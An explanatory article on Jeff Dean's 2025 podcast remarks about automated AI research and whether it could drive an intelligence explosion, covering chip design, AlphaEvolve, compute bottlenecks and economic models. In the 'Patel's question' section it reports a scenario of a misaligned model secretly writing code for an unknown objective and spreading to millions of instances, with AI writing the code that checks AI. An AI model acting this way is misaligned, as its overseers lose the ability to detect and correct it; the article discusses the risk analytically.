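# Jeff Dean on automated AI research and the intelligence explosion in the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview

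## The interview and the question it raised

In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025), an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, two senior Google researchers discussed automated AI research, in which AI systems propose, code, run and assess the experiments that improve AI systems. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether such research could keep accelerating, with each model helping to build a better one, and what would follow if one of those models had the wrong goals. Dean expected large gains from automation and thought engineers could keep it safe.

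### Speakers and date

Jeff Dean was then Google's chief scientist. Patel introduced him and Noam Shazeer as two of the three co-leads of Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Dean had worked on MapReduce and BigTable, systems that spread computation and data over many machines, and on TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning. His 1990 undergraduate thesis was on training neural networks on 32 processors at once. He told Patel that such networks turned out to need about a million times more computing power before they worked on real problems. Shazeer co-invented the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. He first joined Google in 2000, and Dean mentored him there.

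The episode came out on 12 February 2025, but the conversation took place about two months earlier. In the chapter "A new architecture every day?", Dean mentions that 15,000 people had attended the machine-learning conference NeurIPS "last week", and he makes the same remark in "Open research, pros and cons". In "Future of inference scaling" he describes Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, as about a week old. NeurIPS meets in December, so the recording dates from December 2024. (Chapter titles are the safer guide to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, because its time stamps run backwards in places.)

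### What models could do at the end of 2024

Dean's best-known figure, from the chapter "The internal coding model", is that AI models generated 25% of the characters entering Google's code base, under human oversight. He credited the number to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. It measures text rather than engineering work, since a routine line completed by a model can add as many characters as a line that took an engineer a day to think of.

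He also described a Reddit post by someone outside Google who had tried a new experimental model. According to the post, the model wrote a small database system in C from a prompt of about a paragraph. The system had a parser, a query planner and a storage format, and could handle simple queries. Dean had not run the test himself. He said Deep Research could produce an eight-page report with about 50 bibliography entries in a minute or two.

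Longer tasks were harder. In "Automated chips and intelligence explosion" Dean said that models were good at breaking a problem into five to ten steps, and might get a ten-step problem entirely right 80% of the time. He hoped for 90% on problems of 100 to 1,000 steps. These are round numbers for illustration, but they imply a large improvement in reliability per step. If every step has the same independent chance of success *s*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ. An 80% success rate over ten steps then implies about one error in 45 steps. A 90% success rate implies about one in 950 for a 100-step task, and one in 9,500 for a 1,000-step task. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes could reach 90% with a higher error rate.

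Dean hoped that a researcher would be able to ask a system for a variation on an idea from a paper, glance over the experimental code it wrote, and tell it to go ahead. He called that a dream, but thought a lot of progress on it was plausible within a year or two.

### How a company makes a frontier model

To make a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, researchers first think of changes to the architecture (the internal design of the network), the training method or the mix of training data, and try them on small models. They test the promising changes at larger scale and combine those that still work into a recipe for the new model.

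The company then starts the training run, passing text through a network with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In Dean's example, the text contains tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Patel said such runs take three to five months. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model answers people. After testing, the company releases the model through a chat product or an interface for programmers, and can run many copies, called instances, at the same time.

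Dean told Patel that each generation of models improves partly because of hardware and scale, and at least as much because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, architectures and data that get more capability out of the same compute. If he was right, a large part of each advance comes from ideas that people had to think of and test, and a model that could do some of that work would help make its successor.

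### From self-improvement to an intelligence explosion

This process is called recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, describes it as AI systems building the next generation of AI systems, which then build the one after. In a milder form, people stay involved and each model helps them more than the last one did. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability resulting from recursive self-improvement.

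The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from a 1965 article by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

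In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the reasoning as premises. He argues that if AI more intelligent than any human arrives, it will lead to AI that exceeds the cleverest human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. This step assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities, whether a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to prevent it. Chalmers allows decades for the step, though he considers "within years" a reasonable guess. Good's argument can therefore be sound even if the explosion is not sudden.

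Suddenness needs a further assumption about pace. Chalmers quotes a version from 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once AI systems do that work, and themselves run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The waits add up to

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

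however many doublings one counts. More generally, if the first improvement takes *a* years and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, the total is *a*/(1 − *r*) for any *r* below 1. If *r* equals 1, improvements keep arriving at a steady pace and nothing explodes. Physical limits would cut the series short in any real case, as Chalmers points out. He also records that Yudkowsky, who had predicted a singularity by 2021, later marked the article obsolete and dropped the estimate.

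Good's argument is about what machines could do. Misalignment is a problem with their goals, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers intended. Good saw this difficulty. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Misuse is a separate danger, in which people cause harm by using an AI system for bad ends.

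### Patel's question

In "What will 2027 models do?" Patel told Dean that he was underselling the technology, since a company with an autonomous software engineer could start up millions of them. Dean replied that he did not like to hype things that were not finished. Patel then supposed that 10,000 AI researchers together have a 10% chance each year of finding something as important as the Transformer, and that automation makes the research community a thousand times larger. If discoveries rose in proportion, there would be 100 a year, or one every three or four days. Dean said there were probably more researchers than that, and finished Patel's sentence with "a breakthrough a day?" Shazeer answered "Maybe". Nobody defended the assumption that discoveries rise in proportion, which fails if a thousand times as many researchers often find the same things or wait for the same computers.

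In "Automated chips and intelligence explosion", Patel asked whether, if Gemini 3 took two years, the next leap of equal size might take six months, the one after it three months, and the one after that one month. The four leaps would then take 34 months, compared with eight years at a steady pace. The series resembles Yudkowsky's, but Patel had better algorithms in mind as well as faster chips. His loop could also start much earlier than Good's, because Good assumed a machine that already outdid every human at everything, whereas Patel assumed only a model that was a fairly good machine-learning researcher.

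Patel asked both men whether such an explosion of capabilities was possible. Shazeer said "Quite possibly." Dean said "Yeah" and went on to talk about multi-step problems and how much models still had to improve at them. His one-word answer is too slight to count as a prediction.

Patel asked the question most fully in "Fast takeoff and superalignment", where he described two worlds. In the slow one, AI improves over two decades and no version is very different from the one before. If a company botches the post-training of Gemini 3, the model may spread misinformation, and the company then fixes the post-training. In the fast world, the feedback loop turns a model that is a fairly good researcher into a superhuman intelligence between Gemini 4 and Gemini 5, and Patel said that those two years would be the most important in human history. If the model at the start of the loop is misaligned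 and writes code that serves an objective its engineers do not know about, then by the time they find out, they may be dealing with millions of instances, each as good a programmer as Jeff Dean. Patel thought this mistake would be harder to recover from than the botched post-training.

Shazeer put himself closer to the fast scenario, joking that he had stopped cleaning his garage because he was waiting for the robots. Dean did not choose a scenario, though he expected no slowdown in the next few generations of models. The first dangers he named were misinformation and automated hacking, which are mostly misuse. Patel kept returning to misalignment. He asked what tests Gemini 4 would have to pass before Google let it help with AI research, and noted that AI would by then be writing much of the code for the systems that check AI. Dean replied that a person would still decide which changes to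 adopt.

### Who said what

Several of the interview's most striking lines are not Dean's. In "All of Google in one model", Dean and Shazeer had been imagining a very large model that many teams could extend piece by piece, and Shazeer remarked that it would take a "million automated researchers" to invent it all. Dean answered, "It's going to be great." He was clearly enthusiastic, but he gave no date and did not commit Google to anything.

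Shazeer also made the forecast about the world economy. In the segment "World compute demand in 2030", Patel asked how much computing AI would need by that year, and Shazeer said that artificial engineers would almost certainly increase world GDP a hundredfold. If he meant by 2030, output would have to more than double every year from 2024. Dean said he was "not sure" he agreed completely. He called it an interesting thought experiment and added that getting even partway there would take a great deal of compute.

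Patel used the phrase "million evil Jeff Deans" for what a fast feedback loop might produce, and thought that perhaps only something like nuclear war could be worse. Dean joked, "Where do we get the training data?" Shazeer later spoke of a million evil software engineers, but in his version somebody takes Google's model and creates them to hurt others, which turned Patel's example of misalignment into one of misuse. Both guests said they were against it.

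### Departures from Google

Neither man still works at Google. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*, reported on 18 June 2026 that Shazeer was moving to OpenAI. He had left Google twice before, first for a few years until he rejoined in 2012, and again in 2021 to run the chatbot company Character.AI. He returned in 2024 under a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

Dean announced on 5 August 2026 that he too was leaving Google, after 27 years. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), Pichai said that the parting was on good terms and that Google was investing in Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, engineering and science. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) lists its other founders as Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Vinyals was the third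 co-lead of Gemini, so all three co-leads had announced within about seven weeks that they were leaving Google.

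## How AI models would search for better AI models

Google's researchers already test their ideas on small models, then try the promising ones on larger models before adding them to a recipe. In the Dwarkesh Podcast chapter "A new architecture every day?", Dean hoped this process could go 100 times faster, with researchers "gently steering" an automated search instead of "hand-babysitting" their own experiments.

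### From an idea to a recipe

A researcher starts the search by asking for a variation on an idea from a paper. Dean's example was making the method convolutional, so that the network applies the same small filter at every position in its input. The system then writes the code and runs it once the researcher approves. Dean expected some jobs to need more conversation. During a ten-minute job, the system might stop halfway to ask whether the program has to handle video or only images.

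The system then tests the idea in a small-scale experiment. It trains two models much smaller than the one the researcher wants to improve, one with the change and one without it, and compares them. Shazeer said that everyone seemed to want to run experiments at maximum scale, and called this a human problem. Dean thought it would be very helpful to have a problem at 1/1,000 scale, vet 100,000 ideas on it, and scale up the promising ones. He said such an experiment might take an hour or two instead of two weeks.

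Researchers drop most ideas at this stage, since few show much advantage over the existing method. They scale up the others one at a time, combine those that still look good, and test the combination. If it disappoints, they have to find out why. Shazeer also wanted to keep the combined system simple, because complexity slows it down and adds risk, but every researcher wants their own invention in it. The combination that works becomes the recipe, and in Dean's scheme people still decide what goes into it.

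### Directing many agents

Dean has since said more about what steering would involve. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), a recorded talk, an audience member asked how soon an AI could work around the clock at the level of a junior engineer. Dean said it was "probably possible in the next year-ish". The AI would have to run tests, debug performance problems and use engineers' tools as well as write code. He thought it could learn much of this by reading documentation and trying things out in virtual environments. He also wondered how a person would manage 50 virtual interns who mostly do the right thing but occasionally need to consult someone.

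Dean returned to the 50 interns in a February 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, where he said engineers could now delegate fairly complex tasks to coding tools. He suggested grouping the agents into small teams, so that a person deals with about five teams instead of 50 individuals. He said five people with 50 agents each might communicate better than five managers who each coordinate 50 human programmers. Dean did not claim to know how this would work out, and he thought it was still undecided when an agent should interrupt its user.

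He was more certain that agents need clear instructions. If an engineer forgets to mention an important special case, the agent may write a program that fails on it. A vague request might lead to ten different programs, only one of which the engineer wanted. In an automated search, one badly specified goal could spoil thousands of experiments before anybody noticed.

### What 100,000 experiments would cost

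The numbers in the interview can illustrate how much compute the search might use, though they are too imprecise for a forecast. If 1/1,000 scale means 1/1,000 of the compute, then 100,000 tests use as much compute as 100 full training runs. If it means 1/1,000 of the parameters, the tests use much less, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, and researchers usually shrink both together. Each test then uses about a millionth of the compute of a full run, and all 100,000 use about a tenth.

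Automation saves researchers' time, but the experiments still have to run on computers. If a laboratory spreads its small experiments over nine months, it needs 100 times as many chips to finish them 100 times faster, in under three days, unless its chips were mostly idle before or the experiments can be made to use less computation.

Shazeer said an idea that a brilliant researcher is certain about has a 2% chance of working, and that improvements fail to combine about half the time. At those rates, 1,000 ideas yield 20 that work and about 10 that work together. If an automated system tries 100,000 ideas of equal quality, it ends up with about 1,000 that work together. If its ideas are 100 times less likely to work, it ends up with about 10, the same number as from the original 1,000 ideas.

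A low success rate also makes false alarms a problem. Suppose the small test passes every good idea and, by chance, 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 20 good ones and 49 bad ones would pass, so about 70% of the ideas that passed would be bad. This is one reason to have a medium-scale test. Dean and Shazeer gave another in "Debugging at scale", where they said that neural networks tolerate mistakes so well that a bug may make a model only slightly worse, or even better. A small difference between two models may therefore come from a bug rather than the idea being tested.

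Patel's figure of 100 major breakthroughs a year would also be lower if research had diminishing returns. If discoveries rose with the square root of effort instead of in proportion to it, the research community he imagines, a thousand times larger, would make about three a year.

### Combinations and the largest runs

Improvements can interfere with each other. Dean gave the example of a better way to handle video input that interacts unexpectedly with a change in how the training algorithm updates the model's parameters.

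In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much such interactions reduce the combined gain. They compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that the Transformer replaced in language modelling, and estimated separately how much each change cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. Multiplied together, the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the complete modern model achieved only 7.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add, that is about two thirds of the prediction. If ten ideas each cut the compute needed by 10% and the same shortfall applies, the combined gain is about 2.0-fold instead of 2.9-fold.

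The final training run is harder to speed up. Shazeer said that experiments at the largest scale do not get faster. He described them as "N = 1" experiments, which a company runs once before brilliant people sit in a room and try to work out why the model behaves as it does. Dean replied that more and better hardware would help.

The effect on the whole cycle follows from Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out what they gain by speeding up one part of a task. If a share *p* of the time becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

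1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. Suppose that a model takes 12 months, nine of them for small-scale work, and that this work becomes 100 times faster. The cycle shrinks to 3.09 months, an improvement of about 3.9 times. The table shows how much depends on the split.

| Small-scale work, months out of 12 | Cycle speed-up if that work is 100 times faster | Limit if it takes no time at all |
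|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10.8 | 9.2 | 10 |

A company could also keep its 12-month cycle and test many more ideas in each one, so each new model could improve more on the last. Dean seems to have had this partly in mind, since he spoke of vetting "a lot more ideas" for the next generation of models.

### One model that grows

Later in the interview, Dean suggested that researchers could improve parts of one large model instead of training a new model each time. He started from the mixture-of-experts design, which Google used in Gemini 1.5 Pro. This design has many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of input to only a few of them. The experts are normally the same size. Dean wanted some parts to use 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as others, and he wanted separate teams to be able to develop them. One team might train a module for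 Southeast Asian languages and another a module for the programming language Haskell, and each would attach its module to the main model.

The modules could keep growing through distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a large one. In Dean's version, a large module trains a compact copy. The system then deletes the large module, adds new capacity, and trains that capacity on what the copy has not learned. The system could do this in a thousand places at once.

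Patel inferred from this that a company wanting the output of 100 AI engineers rather than 10 would activate a larger part of the model instead of starting more instances. Dean agreed that the compute for one request should vary widely, by a factor of 10,000 between very easy and very hard problems, and perhaps by a million.

A modular model might also avoid part of the problem with the largest runs. Researchers could freeze a full-size model, replace one module, and see what changed without retraining the rest. Shazeer first objected that comparisons are cleaner when both models start from scratch, but he then agreed that changing an existing system with little compute could make research much faster. The method works best for local improvements. For a new architecture, Dean thought engineers could distil the old model into the new one, perhaps module by module.

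Google did not build Gemini this way. Dean said Pathways, the software Google used to train Gemini across many chips, could support such irregular models, but that the company needed evidence of the benefits first. In the Sequoia Capital talk, he said the success of existing methods makes it hard to switch to something very different. In February 2026, he was still saying it would be nice to have modules for 200 languages, robotics and healthcare.

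### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, already automates part of the search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its basic loop. The system keeps a population of computer programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. High-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round.

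According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer sets up this loop by writing the instructions and providing the evaluator and a first version of the code. The system adds a program to the population only if it is correct and ranks near the top. It also keeps some variety among the programs so the search does not settle too early on one kind of solution.

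*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists data-center scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important kernel, a low-level routine that runs on the chips, 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, another example of Amdahl's law. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini models, so in this case an AI system helped to make the training of its successors slightly faster.

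These results are good evidence that an automated search can improve code when a computer can score each attempt quickly and accurately. For example, engineers can time a new kernel directly on the chips that will run it. Dean's proposal also covers new architectures and training methods, for which the score comes from a small model and may not hold for a large one. AlphaEvolve's gains on kernels and scheduling do not test whether results from small models hold for large ones.

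They also leave open how gentle the steering would be. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. Many requirements became clear to them only after they saw early results. This matches Dean's later remarks about clear specifications and suggests that much of the researchers' work would move from running experiments to defining what counts as success.

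### Gains that appear only at scale

Small tests can mislead if an idea's value depends on model size. Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. They define the gain from a new method as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*) compute to match what the old one achieves with *C*. If *f* is the same for every *C*, the gain measured in a small experiment also holds for a large model.

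In tests, transformers with and without the main improvements made after 2017 benefited from extra compute at almost the same rate. Most of these improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold advantage for an early form of the Transformer. In their reconstruction, algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient in total, and changes whose value grows with compute account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

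Their figures also suggest how much a test at 1/1,000 scale could miss. They estimate that the Transformer's advantage grows about 63% a year, while the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that the advantage rises roughly with compute to the power 0.35, so it would be about 11 times smaller with a thousandth of the compute. A change as valuable as the Transformer would still stand out. But a change whose advantage grows with compute at the same rate and is worth a factor of five at full scale would look worse than the existing method in the small test, and Dean's first filter would reject it.

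Advice on how to use compute has changed in a similar way. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later researchers attributed Kaplan's error partly to the small models used in the experiments. The two rules give similar results in the range that Kaplan tested and diverge above it.

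A search could test each idea at several small sizes and measure how its value changes with size. Adding tests at 1/3,000 and 1/10,000 scale would increase the compute needed by less than half. But the measurements would have to be precise, because an error of 0.05 in the exponent changes the estimate for a model 1,000 times larger by about 40%, which is as much as many individual improvements add. Some ideas would therefore still need large tests, which automation speeds up least.

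Gundlach and colleagues got the 352-fold figure by extrapolating far beyond the models they trained, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They did not run experiments on training data, which Dean counts among the main sources of progress, and their study leaves out reinforcement learning and anything newer than 2023. Small-scale screening may work better in these areas.

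*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of the problem. In the usual model, capability (*C*) equals algorithm quality (*A*) times training compute (*T*). In the alternative, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms stop helping once *A* reaches *T*. If *T* is 10 and *A* jumps from 10 to 1,000, capability rises from 100 to 10,000 in the usual model and stays at 100 in the alternative. The paper also offers a more hopeful reading of the historical record, in which researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because compute was growing. If so, a search that rewards improvements in small models might find methods that don't, although nobody knows how many exist.

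### Discovery Loop

Dean is now trying to build such a search at his own company, Discovery Loop. The company says on its website that it aims to automate the whole experimental cycle, from proposing an experiment and running it to studying the result and trying again, with thousands of experiments in parallel. It will start with machine-learning research and use the results to improve its own technology. After that it wants to pursue goals such as better medicines, cheaper solar energy and clean water. The founders believe their approach can handle any learning loop in science or engineering "with measurable outcomes", a condition that AlphaEvolve's evaluators must also meet. In the February 2026 interview, Dean had said that training models well in fields where answers are hard to verify was an open problem.

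Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures, one of the company's two lead investors, published excerpts from Dean's launch announcement. Dean wrote that "we're going to be our own first customers", because rapid feedback is the way to build something amazing. Constantin cites an interview with the four founders by Steven Levy of Wired, who reported that the idea for the company was then only weeks old.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with cloud computing, Fortune (2026) reported. Dean (2026) wrote in *Our Seed Round*, a post of 2 December, that the company's first funding round raised $1.2 billion. He listed Alphabet among the investors but did not give the size of its share. The company had not disclosed its valuation either, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. In August, Business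 Insider had reported talks at a valuation of around $10 billion.

By December the company had 43 people. Dean wrote that they had built their own systems for version control, file storage, scheduling and coding, and had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure. That is about 42 loops a day since the launch. Dean did not say how many experiments a loop contains or how many loops led to an improvement, so readers can't tell from the total whether the search works.

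Dean also wrote that the team's productivity per person was at least ten times what its members had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not name. A small, experienced team with new tools and plenty of compute might well be unusually productive even without automated research. The company has begun to share early results with a few other companies, but Dean did not announce a model, a paper or a product in his post.

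## Whether faster research becomes an intelligence explosion

An automated search can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion, which also requires the time between successive models to keep shrinking. In Patel's example, that time falls from two years to six months, then to three months and one month. Shazeer answered "Quite possibly" and Dean "Yeah", but neither explained why it would shrink at that rate. Dean had just described how AI could also speed up the hardware by designing the chips it runs on.

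### Faster chip design

Dean said that designing a chip takes about 150 people 12 to 18 months, and that TSMC then needs about four months to manufacture it. He wanted a few people to direct an automated search that would explore many possible designs and get feedback from every stage of the process. Chip designers now have to guess which algorithms will matter in two to two and a half years. Dean hoped they would need to look only six to nine months ahead, which would let them specialise chips more closely.

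Manufacturing is harder to shorten. Dean said the most advanced chips take three to five months to manufacture, and that this time was increasing because newer chips have more metal layers. If design takes 18 months and manufacturing takes four, even instant design would make the whole cycle only 5.5 times faster.

A four-month minimum per step lengthens the first four steps of Patel's sequence only slightly, from 34 months to 38 (24 + 6 + 4 + 4). After that, every step takes four months, so the company's pace stops rising at three leaps a year, six times the original pace.

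This minimum applies only if each model has to wait for chips that the previous model designed. Patel pointed out that training runs take three to five months, so a company could train one model while the factory makes chips for the next. Dean answered "Potentially." He and Shazeer also said algorithms can advance quickly because new ones run on existing chips.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Dean's proposal would speed up chip technology, but chip production would still depend on building and equipping plants.

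### The dispute over AlphaChip

Dean had already worked on automating part of chip design. He and colleagues at Google, including Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, wrote *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), which described the system later named AlphaChip. The system uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a score, to decide where to put large components such as memory blocks on a chip. The paper reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip for three generations of its TPUs, the chips it uses to train and run Gemini.

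Other researchers doubted the comparison. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method as well as they could from public information. They found that both simulated annealing (an older search technique) and a commercial design tool usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test had left out pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips first, and had used much less compute than the original. The missing pre-training is a serious flaw in the test, because learning from earlier chips was a main claimed advantage of the method. But outsiders cannot check Google's best evidence, which comes from confidential TPU designs.

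Google's use of AlphaChip over several generations suggests that its engineers find it worthwhile. But AlphaChip handles only placement, and engineers also have to choose the architecture, write the logic and verify that it works. AlphaEvolve has since simplified an arithmetic circuit for a TPU, which is also a small part of the job. These results support Dean's hope for better chips more than his hope of cutting the 12 to 18 months to a few months.

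### Longer tasks

Dean set a demanding target for reliability, a rise from 80% success on ten-step problems to 90% on problems of 100 to 1,000 steps. If steps fail independently, the error rate per step has to fall about 21-fold for 100 steps and about 210-fold for 1,000. Shazeer said this needed no new hardware, though he would welcome it.

The evaluation organisation METR measures something similar. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person with relevant expertise takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported on 20 November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons double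 about every 3.6 months.

Human time is a different measure from Dean's count of steps, since one step may take a minute and another a day. The two can still be roughly compared by assuming that errors occur at a constant rate per hour of human work, so that a 27-fold longer horizon means a 27-fold lower error rate. That reduction is slightly more than Dean's 100-step target requires and about an eighth of what the 1,000-step target requires. At METR's rate of doubling, models would reach the 1,000-step target in about 11 months.

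Under the same assumption, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about four hours at 90%, so a model with that horizon can still fail often on a day's work. The estimate is crude, because METR changed its tasks between the two dates and long tasks may be difficult in ways that short ones are not. Still, Dean's target no longer looks remote. Reaching it would give laboratories better automated researchers, but how much those researchers could speed up progress depends on how hard new ideas are to find.

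### When ideas get harder to find

Better AI researchers find improvements faster, but each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas. Economists describe the balance between these effects by the return on research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Even if AI systems do all the research, and better software lets a company run proportionally more of them, progress accelerates only when the return is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

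Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from historical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimated how large the effect might be. They assumed that AI has fully automated AI research and that compute stays fixed. Their simulation drew three uncertain quantities at random, namely the initial speed-up from automation (2 to 32 times), the return on research (0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

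If researchers do not duplicate each other's work, a return of 1.2 means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 89% as long as the one before. At 3.6 it takes 61% as long, and at 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long. Even a return above 1 can therefore accelerate progress fairly gently. At 1.2, the time between model generations halves with each generation only if each one improves efficiency 64-fold, or six doublings. At a return of 2, a fourfold improvement is enough.

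Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Each of the last three leaps in Patel's scenario would have taken two years at the old pace, so together they fit six years of progress into ten months, which falls between these two cases. On these estimates, his scenario is plausible once AI can do all the research, though it may not be the most likely outcome.

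The estimate of software's limits is especially weak. One author explained in the comments on Davidson and Houlden's article that it came from interviewing people about how far efficiency could exceed the human brain's, then having others review the answers. He accepted a reader's objection that the true uncertainty was "way bigger" than in the simulation. A wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions, and also to small ones if the limits turned out to be close.

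### Whether researchers can replace compute

A laboratory with a million automated researchers still needs computers for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this constraint to the model. They write the rate at which algorithm quality *A* improves as

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

where *K* is research compute, *L* is the work of human and AI researchers, and *F* combines them into effective research effort. The constant θ sets the overall productivity. If φ is below 1, further proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

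The crucial number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Careful thought can replace many experiments if σ is above 1, but extra researchers eventually add little if it is below 1. The table shows how much research effort rises if compute stays fixed and researchers and compute have equal weight.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with a million times the researchers | Condition for an explosion |
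|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | about 250,000 times | φ + λ > 1 |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | φ + λ/2 > 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times | φ > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because it would let a fixed number of human researchers cause an explosion without AI. A software-only explosion is therefore unlikely if σ is below 1.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as expected if they can easily substitute one for the other. The resulting estimate was σ = 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

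Shazeer's view of compute fits this result. He told Patel that leading laboratories had "plenty of compute", probably a million times as much as it took to train the first Transformer. But the models they want to improve have grown too. Whitfill and Wu's second version of the model therefore counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments now take more compute, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help unless the company also runs more large experiments.

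Dean's proposal to test ideas at 1/1,000 scale allows many more experiments, but in Whitfill and Wu's second model, this gain happens only once. If small experiments always stand in for ones 1,000 times larger, progress is faster, but the condition for an explosion stays the same. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

The data are too poor to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second version depends on measuring that number. They acknowledge that the second version's estimate "could be badly wrong". Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff.

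The first version also has problems. Its estimate falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67 when only data from 2020 onwards is used, so σ could easily be below 1. The estimate falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar across these checks, but 0.89 is below 1, where they think an explosion is implausible.

Laboratories also have to divide their compute between experiments and the AI systems doing the research. Shazeer expected much of the near-term "takeoff" to come from models that think harder about each problem. He thought there was a lot of room for this, because running a model was at least a million times cheaper than hiring a software engineer. Dean said that ten times as much compute for thinking gave better answers, but he wanted a bigger improvement for the money.

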